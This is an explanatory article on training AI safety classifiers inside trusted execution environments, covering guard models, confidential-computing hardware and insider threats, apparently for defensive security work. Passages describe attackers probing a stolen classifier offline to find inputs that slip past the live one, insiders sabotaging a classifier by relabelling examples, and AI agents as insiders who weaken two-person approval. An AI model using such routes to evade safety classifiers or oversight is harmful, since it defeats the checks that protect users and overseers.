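# Training safety models inside trusted execution environments within an organisation

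## What safety models and trusted execution environments are

A safety model is a machine-learning model that judges whether a text or an action breaks a written policy, such as a rule against instructions for building weapons. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs in it. A developer that trains its safety models inside TEEs wants to keep its own staff, as well as intruders and hosting companies, from accessing the training data and the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

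Both technologies are in commercial use, but apparently no developer has published an account of training a safety classifier inside a TEE. The case for such training rests largely on how the hardware works and on measurements made with other models.

### Safety models

Companies that run chatbots and agents use safety models to check what users ask and what the main model answers. These safety models are also called content classifiers, guard models, guardrails or monitors. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrails that take a long policy document as input, describes the usual kind as a lightweight classifier that screens prompts and responses against a fixed list of hazards.

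A current example is NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a model with about 8 billion weights built from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1. It reads a user's message, with or without the chatbot's reply, and labels each "safe" or "unsafe". It also lists the categories of harm involved, from a standard set of 23. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks in Hindi for an AK-47 for self-defence. The model labels the message unsafe, under guns and illegal weapons, and the chatbot's refusal safe.

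OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with roughly 20 and 120 billion weights, that take a developer's written policy along with the content and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A traditional classifier instead learns the policy's boundary only from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, so changing the policy requires retraining.

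The two kinds of model overlap. NVIDIA's model also takes its list of categories from the prompt, and the list may include categories absent from its training. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The company uses both kinds in-house. Small, fast classifiers pick out content in a sensitive domain such as biology, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. Safety Reasoner needed labelled data too, since OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. Developers of a model that takes its policy as input therefore still have to collect safe and unsafe material labelled with verdicts.

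Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. In that field, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, which for a language model is the next word or word fragment, and the "policy model" is the model being trained. In content moderation, a policy is a written document. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) involves both senses, because it uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization to train an image classifier that justifies its decisions from the text of a written policy. From here on, "policy model" means a safety model that applies a written policy.

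### The contents of a training run

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes the training of a newer, smaller policy model, which has 4 billion weights and started from Google's Gemma 3. The labelled examples are prompts, images and replies with verdicts. Human annotators gave many of the verdicts, and other models judged some of the synthetic material. A few of the sources are themselves sensitive. For example, some replies came from an internal model that NVIDIA had trained to write unsafe replies. The training set also includes written policies, with examples of how to apply them.

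The training program then repeats a cycle. It runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the labels, and computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each trainable weight were changed slightly. The optimiser then uses the gradient to make small changes to the weights. NVIDIA used a common optimiser, AdamW, which stores two running averages for each trainable weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. These averages are called the optimiser state. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually the optimiser state, so that it does not have to start over after a crash. It also writes logs, which record the error, the training speed and sometimes pieces of the training text.

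Reinforcement learning can require additional models in memory. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for user-defined policies, uses two such models only during training: a value model, which estimates how well an answer is likely to score, and a frozen reference model. Its training set also contains policy variants that change a permission, a threshold or an exception while the interaction being judged stays the same. Anyone who read those variants would have a fairly good idea of what is allowed and what isn't, so the written policy can deserve as much protection as the examples.

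Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the starting model, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and trains only small matrices that it adds to some of the large ones. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are the small matrices, r (the rank) is the length of their shorter side and α is a scaling factor. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. NVIDIA used LoRA for both of its models, with rank 8 for the larger one and rank 16 for the smaller. When anyone can download the starting model, as with Llama and Gemma, the small matrices are the only weights worth stealing, because they hold everything the developer has added.

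### Data at rest, in transit and in use

In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, distinguishes between data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). Encryption of disks and network links is now routine, so someone who steals a drive or taps a cable can't read the data without the keys.

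Data in use is hard to protect because ordinary training arithmetic needs unencrypted numbers. The program must decrypt the examples and weights before it starts, and they then stay readable in memory, along with the gradients and optimiser state. This is true of both the main processor (CPU) and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation. The program runs on an operating system and, on most shared servers, a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. These and the machine's administrators make up the host, which can read the memory it manages. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of its customers' virtual machines. An administrator of a developer's own cluster has the same access, and could copy a model out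 of memory without touching an encrypted disk.

Chip makers address this problem with confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium defines as the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. Homomorphic encryption is a mathematical alternative that computes on data while it stays encrypted, but the consortium rates its speed as low and that of a typical TEE as medium to high. A TEE is faster because it computes on unencrypted data, as *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on training decision trees privately, notes. The hardware encrypts the data again before it leaves for memory, or blocks outside access in some other way.

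### Confidentiality, integrity and attestation

The consortium defines a TEE as an environment that gives some level of assurance of confidentiality, meaning that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside it, and integrity, meaning that they cannot alter that data or the running code. Under its definition, unauthorised parties can include the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, and even the infrastructure's owner.

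Someone at a distance also needs a way to check that the TEE is real. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the consortium's executive director, explains why with an example. He asks an acquaintance to run a program in a TEE because he does not trust the man to leave it alone. The acquaintance says the program is running in a TEE, but Bursell would have to trust him to believe it, and the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

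Attestation lets someone check what software was loaded into a trusted execution environment (TEE) without taking another person's word for it. The hardware produces a signed report containing a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of that software. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The person relying on the TEE, or a service acting for that person, compares the measurement with the expected value before sending any secrets.

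Definitions differ on whether a TEE must support attestation. The consortium lists it as a feature a TEE may have and requires it only for confidential computing. ANSSI excludes from its analysis environments that cannot prove remotely what they run, such as Arm's TrustZone. The stricter usage makes more sense for training, since a developer has no good reason to send decryption keys to an environment it cannot check.

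The trusted computing base of a TEE is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for its protection to hold. Confidential computing aims to remove the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware from that base. The processor, its firmware and whatever software the developer runs inside the TEE remain in it. The developer's software has to be trusted because it can leak data even when the TEE is sound, as a training program would if it wrote its examples to an unencrypted log.

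### From enclaves to confidential GPUs

The Open Mobile Terminal Platform, a standards body in the mobile phone industry, first formalised TEEs in 2006. Intel brought a different form of TEE to PC processors in 2015 with SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which protects part of a single process inside a region of encrypted memory called an enclave. Programmers had to split an application in two, with the sensitive computation inside the enclave and an untrusted part outside to deal with the operating system.

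A small enclave is easier to review, which was much of the attraction, but splitting the program was laborious in practice. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, says complex development, limited software compatibility and poor performance held back adoption, and ANSSI adds that these enclaves lacked GPU support. The lack of GPU support alone would have made SGX impractical for training a model with billions of weights.

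AMD moved the boundary outwards with SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), which protects a whole virtual machine. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and Arm's CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) take the same approach. An existing application runs inside such a confidential virtual machine without changes to its source code, but the trusted computing base is larger because it includes a complete guest operating system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports that server hardware makers also accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for very low overhead when they moved from the original SGX to the TEEs that now dominate servers.

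GPUs were the last to gain this kind of protection, when NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper-generation H100 in 2022. The later Blackwell generation kept the mode, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to an attached GPU and encrypts the traffic between the two. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists large-scale training and inference (running a finished model) among the uses of this combination. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that on some Blackwell servers the protection covers up to eight GPUs working together. Eight such GPUs have ample memory for fine-tuning a safety model of 4 or 8 billion weights, so a developer could in principle train one within a single protected server.

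### Inside one organisation

Vendors mostly present confidential computing as a matter between companies. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way lack of trust among the owner of a model, the owner of the data and the provider of the machines. A developer that trains its own safety model may be all three, since it wrote the policy, collected the examples, owns the weights and perhaps owns the data centre. Any distrust is then between people and systems in the same company. The engineer who maintains the servers does not need to see the examples, and a software agent that schedules jobs does not need a copy of the weights.

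Trusted execution environments can be used within an organisation. The consortium's definition explicitly covers servers on an organisation's own premises, and NVIDIA's post discusses firms that want to run models on infrastructure they operate without exposing data or weights to administrators. ANSSI gives a rogue employee as an example of a malicious administrator.

Most organisations handle the problem with permissions. NVIDIA, for instance, applied the principle of least privilege to the data and development of its 8-billion-weight model, giving people only the access their work requires. Software enforces such rules, and a sufficiently senior administrator can usually change them or read the data directly from memory. A TEE moves part of the enforcement into the processor, where administrator privileges do not override it.

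A developer that owns its machines instead of renting them can lock the server room and decide who enters it. ANSSI similarly recommends that users who fear an actively hostile provider move to dedicated hardware and use confidential computing there as an additional defence. However, ANSSI warns in the same paper that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. That administrator can be an employee, so the warning also applies in-house.

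A cloud customer can keep its keys outside the provider's control. When a developer trains on its own hardware, however, the same person may be able to administer the host, approve the training code and decide which TEE receives the keys. That person could approve a program that copies the data out, and isolating the TEE from the host would not prevent this. The developer therefore has to divide these powers among several people before a TEE can protect the training run from any one of them. Those people could still read everything if they acted together.

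## Why a developer would guard a training run from its own organisation

Dividing control of a training run among several people slows the work down, and a TEE adds engineering work. A developer needs a good reason to accept both for a model with only a few billion weights. The reason may be to protect the training data or the finished weights, and for most safety models, protecting the data is the stronger reason.

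### What the training data gives away

To teach a classifier to recognise dangerous requests, a developer has to collect some. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic guards its Claude Opus 4 model with classifiers trained on weapons-related prompts. A detailed technical question can be sensitive in itself, and answers are more so. NVIDIA's training set includes unsafe replies. If a similar set covered weapons, a thief who took it might get the answers along with the questions.

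The training data for a safety model probably also includes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme "with substantial rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks of our defenses", and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for more. A confirmed report is an obvious training example, but it is also a working attack until the developer fixes the weakness.

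A developer may also want to train on conversations that an earlier classifier flagged, on abuse reports, or on a customer's private moderation policy. There is less public evidence that developers do this, but the harm from a leak is clear. A flagged conversation may identify a user who did nothing wrong, since classifiers make mistakes. An abuse report may name a victim. A customer's policy reveals its thresholds, which helps people who want to stay just under them.

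*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, leaves training data out of scope, partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from aggregators and so don't have exclusive control of it. This applies to the text used to train a general-purpose chatbot, but much less to safety data. Bounty reports and flagged conversations may exist in only a few places, all under the developer's control, so protecting them is feasible as well as useful.

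However, a TEE protects the data at only some stages. Annotators have to read the examples to label them, and someone has to clean and merge the files. If the same examples also sit in a shared folder, encrypting the training server's memory does very little to protect them.

### What someone could do with the weights

An attacker can practise privately on a stolen classifier, even if it only outputs labels and so gives them no dangerous abilities. Probing the live classifier shows up in the developer's logs, and RAND recommends that developers block jailbreak attempts, suspend accounts after severe ones and limit how fast one set of credentials can query a model. None of this applies to a stolen copy, so the attacker can test as many inputs as their own computer can process, then send only the promising ones to the real service.

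How much this helps the attacker depends on the other defences. A second classifier may still block an input that passes the stolen one, or the main model may refuse it. Retraining the deployed classifier also makes the stolen copy a less accurate match. The argument doesn't apply to safety models that developers publish, as NVIDIA and OpenAI have done. RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies. The case for protecting weights therefore applies only to private classifiers, and is strongest when a live product depends heavily on one.

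Besides stealing a model, an insider could sabotage it. Someone who wants certain requests to get through could alter the weights during training or relabel a few hundred examples, and ordinary tests might not reveal the resulting blind spot. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, includes preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". Bursell proposes running training in a TEE partly for this reason. Attestation would produce a certificate, included in the finished model, that lets users trace the model to particular data sets and a particular training program. The hardware would stop an administrator from changing labels in memory, but it would not detect examples that were mislabelled before they were loaded.

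### Who can reach an ordinary run

Cluster administrators have the widest access, since the host can read the memory of an ordinary job. They are also the people a TEE stops most directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, the hypervisor and host operating system never hold the keys to the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also detects tampering with the memory, and the encryption covers traffic between GPUs. An administrator can still stop the job or delete its files, and one with physical access to the machine may be able to attack the hardware.

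Engineers on other teams usually get access to a model through its files. Training produces checkpoints, someone copies one to a shared disk to debug it, and the copy stays there. Under RAND's benchmark for moderately secure organisations, there may be "multiple untracked copies of the weights within the internal organization network". A TEE helps if checkpoints leave it only in encrypted form and the keys go only to approved programs, because a colleague who finds a checkpoint then can't decrypt it. It doesn't keep the weights from the engineers who write the approved training code.

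The harm an intruder can do with stolen credentials depends on whose they are. An ordinary engineer's login, or even a host administrator's, gives access only to encrypted memory and files, but the login of someone who controls the keys may let the intruder decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running finished models in TEEs, gives the example of an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account. Even with the TEE working correctly, the attacker can find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them, edit the key's access policy and decrypt the weights.

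A TEE would also not have prevented some reported breaches. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, describes two. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's limited-release Mythos Preview model. Encrypting a training server's memory doesn't protect internal messages, and it doesn't keep out people who use access the developer has given to someone else.

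If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company's staff can also reach the run. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that an espionage team inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google with unlimited physical access could extract weights from a machine running a finished model "without too much difficulty". The post does not demonstrate such an attack. A training machine would be an even better target because it also holds the data. A TEE blocks remote access through the provider's hypervisor, but it gives much weaker protection against someone with physical access to the server.

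A TEE gives the same protection against an automated agent as against a person with the same access. It stops an agent that schedules jobs or repairs servers as it would a human administrator, but an agent that writes or approves training code is as dangerous as an engineer who does the same. Technical limits matter more for agents than for people because other controls work less well on agents. RAND's measures against human insiders include background checks and warnings of prosecution, which have no obvious effect on software. Two-person approval may also be weaker than it looks if copies of one model both write and review a change.

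### RAND's recommendations

RAND based its 2024 report partly on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. The report's urgent priorities include "Implement insider threat programs" and "Incorporate confidential computing to secure the weights during use and reduce the attack surface." RAND judged confidential computing harder to put in place than the other measures, but reported strong industry consensus behind it.

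RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and describes a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Its measures are mostly organisational. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, security staff review sensitive actions, and the number of people able to copy the weights is capped at 20. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

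RAND's formal benchmark first requires confidential computing at SL4, where the main opponents are state-sponsored hackers. A developer that uses a TEE against a disgruntled employee, an SL3 threat, is therefore doing more than the benchmark requires.

RAND also attached conditions to the SL4 measure:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks, which RAND said the GPU implementations of the time lacked.
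- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's response and nothing else.

The last condition applies to a finished model answering questions. A training run has to output a trained model, so a developer would need a different rule, such as releasing the weights only if they are encrypted for another approved TEE. For SL5, RAND imagines a sealed device that supports fine-tuning, with hardware limits on the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) so that nobody can use it to extract the weights. But it expects most SL5 training to happen on a completely isolated network.

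In mid-2024, a RAND report called confidential computing for this purpose "still nascent and not production-ready". The hardware has since expanded to eight-GPU servers, but the report's warning about physical attacks is less dated. On that point, it is safer to rely on than RAND's later guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The guide mentions enclaves that are "tamper-proof against physical access", but attributes the claim to Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets.

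*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to techniques and design know-how, which are compact and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The people consulted for the paper rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Its central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means reducing the number of people and machines that hold the whole secret. A written moderation policy is more like know-how than like a terabyte of weights, because someone who has read it can remember the important parts. A TEE can keep administrators from reading the policy, but it can't stop the people who wrote it from leaking it.

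### What developers have promised

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it was investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the security and deployment standards the company adopted in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. A companion page, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, reports more than 100 security controls, which mainly target "sophisticated non-state actors". They include "two-party authorization for model weight access", stricter change management, and an allowlist of programs that may run on staff computers. Anthropic also introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

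Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, lists employees among the threats. The May 2025 version distinguished basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can request it for a limited time. If a developer applied this distinction to a classifier's training run, the cluster's administrators would count as sophisticated insiders, and they are the people a TEE is best at excluding. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.2 took effect on April 29, 2026.

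More recent statements support the same conclusion but don't mention training classifiers. The Frontier Safety Roadmap discusses preventing dangerous use of models "via product surfaces and within Anthropic itself". In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" and malicious changes to those weights as critical safety incidents. A small classifier would probably not be a covered model, since the proposal bases coverage on training cost.

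These statements mostly concern the large models that the classifiers protect, and none is a promise to train safety models inside TEEs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, one level below where RAND calls for confidential computing.

### Whether ordinary controls would be enough

The obvious objection is that a developer has no need to hide things from itself, because it hires its own staff, can vet and prosecute them, and already has access controls. If those seem too weak, it can require two people to approve anything sensitive, or put the training server in a locked room with no network connection. These measures are all more familiar than confidential computing, and most organisations should probably adopt them first.

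| Protection | Whom or what it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and logging | Staff without permission | Administrators who can change permissions or read memory | Routine administration |
| Two-person approval | One person acting alone through the official route | Any route around the approval system; two people acting together | Delay to each change |
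| Isolated cluster | Remote intruders; bulk copying over a network | People who may enter the room | Separate machines, guards, inconvenient work |
| Output limits | Copying of very large files | Small files, including many safety data sets | Quotas on legitimate work |
| TEE | The host's software and administrators | Approved code, key administrators, some physical attacks | Suitable hardware, engineering effort, some speed |
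| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever holds the decryption key | Far too much computation |
| Multi-party computation | Any one participant | Participants who collude | Heavy computation and network traffic |

RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass a two-person approval system, for instance by opening files directly instead of using the standard tools. On an ordinary server, an administrator can bypass it by copying the host's memory. A TEE prevents this, but it also needs two-person approval for the training code and the key policy, so the two measures work much better together than alone.

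Isolating the network is a stronger alternative to a TEE. RAND's SL3 benchmark would let engineers run any code on an isolated network, provided its external connections are off and no storage devices enter or leave the room. RAND calls this promising for flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale than its other options. Scaling matters less here, because a safety model can fit on one server. A small team that owns such a server, and trusts the two or three people who look after it, might get most of the benefit of a TEE by keeping the server isolated in a locked room. The case for a TEE is much stronger when the developer rents its machines, or trains on a large shared cluster that dozens of people and agents administer.

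Output limits suit safety models badly. They work for frontier models because the files are enormous. RAND gives the example of a server limited to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour, and suggests that approved researchers might each have a monthly quota of one gigabyte. A LoRA adapter (the small trained matrices) is much smaller than a frontier model. At rank 8, an adapter covering every large matrix of an 8-billion-weight Llama model holds about 21 million numbers, or 42 megabytes at 16 bits each. Sending it out at RAND's hourly rate would take a little over four days. Fifty thousand text examples of two kilobytes each would take about ten days. Either would fit easily within one researcher's monthly quota.

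Lowering the limit doesn't help much. For large models, RAND suggests a limit of one per cent of the model's size per year. For that adapter, this comes to about 420 kilobytes a year, which may be less than the run's own logs. RAND warns that the approach "may cease to be tenable" if much smaller models become dangerous to release, and safety models are already small enough to raise the same problem.

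Homomorphic encryption would in principle be the neatest solution, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that such methods were not mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Training is even harder because it also requires computing gradients.

Multi-party computation splits the data into shares and gives each to a different participant. They compute the result together, and no single share reveals anything. For large models, this also takes far more computation and communication than ordinary training. It protects the data only if the participants are independent, because administrators who run all the machines can put the shares back together. Inside one organisation, a developer would therefore have to create separate teams with separate systems, which is a larger change than dividing control over a TEE's keys.

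The objection holds in some settings. A developer with one well-guarded server may not need a TEE, and a developer without access controls or a review process shouldn't start with one. The objection fails where many people or agents can administer the machines, because ordinary controls there depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to train staff to report concerns, but apparently nobody noticed anything in the remaining cases.

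### The lack of a public example

There appears to be no public case of a developer training a safety model inside a TEE. The nearest experimental work concerns other models. For example, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) studied the speed of training across several GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

The nearest published argument comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. For models that need RAND's SL4 or above, they suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, "so they are not directly accessible even to the model owner itself". They say the owner can either harden its ordinary training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as an encrypted copy exists, or run all of training inside a TEE. They left the design of the second option to others.

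## How CPUs and GPUs keep a training job private from the host

A training batch for a classifier with 8 billion weights might contain 32 labelled prompts, about 64 kilobytes of text. The batch starts on an encrypted disk and moves into the memory of a confidential virtual machine, also called the guest. The guest converts the text to numbers and sends them to a GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices in the same machine. When several GPUs share the work, they exchange gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs. A run across several servers also uses the ordinary network.

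The keys and the host's view change along this route:

| Where the data is | Who holds the key | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Software in the guest | Encrypted blocks; which ones the guest reads, and when |
| The guest's private memory | The CPU's memory controller | How much memory the guest has and when it runs; on some AMD systems, the ciphertext |
| PCIe | NVIDIA's driver in the guest, and the GPU | Encrypted data; the size, direction and timing of transfers; some details of commands |
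| GPU memory on an H100 or B200 | Nobody (unencrypted, behind a firewall) | A few hardware registers; the server's power use |
| NVLink on Hopper | Nobody (unencrypted) | All traffic, for someone who can tap the links or switches |
| NVLink on Blackwell | The GPUs | The volume and timing of traffic, for someone who can tap the links |
| Network | Software in the two guests | Encrypted packets; their size, timing and destination |

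### From the disk to the guest's memory

Disks and network cards normally use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's memory without involving the CPU. The host controls these devices, so they cannot access a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The guest instead exchanges data with them through a shared area of memory that the host can read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which software in the guest encrypts whatever passes through that area. Linux guests typically use LUKS for disks and TLS for network connections. When the guest needs a training batch, the disk puts encrypted blocks in the shared area, and the guest copies them into private memory and decrypts them there. The guest uses a key that a key service released to it after attestation.

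Ordinary disk encryption hides the examples, but it doesn't stop the host from putting back an older version of a block. An administrator could use this to undo corrections to the labels without reading them. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues prevent this in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* with a Linux tool called dm-verity. It hashes each block of the data set, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. The guest checks every block it reads against this tree of hashes. Attestation can include the root hash, so the developer can confirm which data set the run used. The tool works only on data that doesn't change, so checkpoints need a different safeguard.

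The host can also record which blocks the guest reads and when. If the data set is small, the guest can avoid most of this exposure by reading all of it into private memory at the start and choosing its batches there. For example, fifty thousand examples of two kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes.

### How TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both encrypt a guest's private memory with a key unique to that guest. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller applies the key as data enters and leaves the chip, and no software can read the key. Encryption alone would let the host overwrite the guest's memory, move pages around or restore old ciphertext, so both designs also control who may change each page.

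Intel isolates the guest's memory from the host with the TDX module, a signed program that runs in a special CPU mode between the hypervisor and the guest. The hypervisor has to go through the module to give the guest private memory or take it away, and it can't edit the private mappings itself. Host software that tries to read private memory doesn't even get the ciphertext. TDX can also store a message authentication code with each small piece of memory. This is a short value computed from the contents with a secret key. If the code doesn't match the contents when the guest reads the memory, the hardware shuts the virtual machine down.

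SEV-SNP uses a Reverse Map Table, which records the guest that owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and the address where that guest expects to find it. The CPU checks the table before each write and blocks the host from writing to a guest's page. The guest must also accept each page before using it, so the hypervisor can't swap one page for another unnoticed. SEV-SNP prevents bad writes but can't detect altered contents, because it has no authentication codes. The original design lets the host read the ciphertext, and the same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. A host that monitors the ciphertext can therefore tell when a value changes and when it changes back.

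Replay means putting old but genuine ciphertext back where it came from. In a training run, this could restore earlier weights, or a permission setting that the guest has since changed. Host software can't do this under SEV-SNP or TDX, because the hardware blocks or detects its writes. Someone with equipment attached to the memory is harder to stop, because neither design keeps a protected count of how often each piece of memory has changed. SEV-SNP doesn't check the memory's contents, and TDX would accept an old value if its old authentication code came back with it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the hardware detects replay, which is right for an attack by the hypervisor but too strong for a physical attack on the memory. The paper studies speed and doesn't test any security property. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security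 flaws in the two designs.

### A larger trusted computing base than SGX

The original version of Intel's SGX did keep such a count, using a tree of counters that covered all enclave memory and had its root inside the processor. Even a physical attacker who restored old memory would cause a mismatch. However, every memory access required extra checks, and early processors reserved at most 128 megabytes for enclaves, far less than the 16 gigabytes needed to hold the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each.

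SGX also had a much smaller trusted computing base, with no guest operating system. A confidential virtual machine for training adds a guest operating system, NVIDIA's driver, the GPU's firmware, the Python interpreter and a training framework with all its dependencies. TDX adds Intel's module, and SEV-SNP adds the firmware of a small security processor on AMD's chip. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in any of these may be able to read the training batch.

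Guo and colleagues warn that a badly configured confidential virtual machine can expose its applications to the guest's own administrator, for example through a remote login. This matters a great deal inside one organisation, where the person who looks after the servers may also build the guest's disk image. A developer should remove remote login from the image, along with any other service that training doesn't need.

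Confidential containers shorten the list of software the developer has to review. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and a confidential container runs that package in its own small virtual machine with a minimal operating system. A policy lists the hashes of the container images that may run. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a version that downloads and unpacks the images only inside the encrypted guest, where the host can't inspect or alter them. The trusted computing base is still far larger than an SGX enclave's.

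### How the GPU joins the protected environment

A GPU has its own processors, firmware and memory, which TDX and SEV-SNP don't cover. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode covers them, but only when used with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of the design from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on an H100.

Secure boot comes first and stops the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. It starts with a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor, whose firmware is also checked by a separate security chip on some boards. The driver in the guest then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and the Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature before that firmware can run. A third processor, SEC2, handles several security tasks, such as checking signed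 commands. If an administrator installs modified firmware, the GPU should therefore fail to start in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues could not observe every step, because some of the handover between these processors happens inside the chip.

The GPU also blocks the host from reaching a protected region that holds most of its memory. A firewall hides most of the control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the hardware. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode this fell to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not documented what they all do. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain why these registers need to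 be exposed.

The driver and the GPU then agree on keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. The host carries their messages but doesn't learn the resulting shared secret. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Thirty-two are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU and use different keys for each direction. The rest protect commands, error reports and other control traffic.

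One copy of these keys is in the guest's memory, where the driver runs, so someone who breaks into the guest can also read the GPU's traffic, even if the GPU's own hardware is secure. The guest also has to check the GPU's attestation before it sends any data, because otherwise it has no evidence that it is connected to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

### Across PCIe through the bounce buffer

The batch is now in the guest's private memory as a list of numbers, and the GPU is not allowed to read it there. The two sides use a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that holds only encrypted data:

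1. Software in the guest encrypts the batch and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks and decrypts it, then writes the result to the GPU's protected memory.

Results and checkpoints take the same route in reverse.

The encryption method is AES-GCM, which hides a message and reveals any change to it. It encrypts block *i* of a message as Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(IV, *i*), where Pᵢ is the original block, E_K is the AES cipher under the key K, IV is a number used for only one message, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The sender also computes a short authentication tag from the ciphertext, the key and the IV. Each channel increases its IV after every message, and the receiver checks the tag against the IV it expects next. If the host changes one bit or resends an old message, the check fails. Data on the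 PCIe link is therefore protected against replay, unlike data in the guest's main memory.

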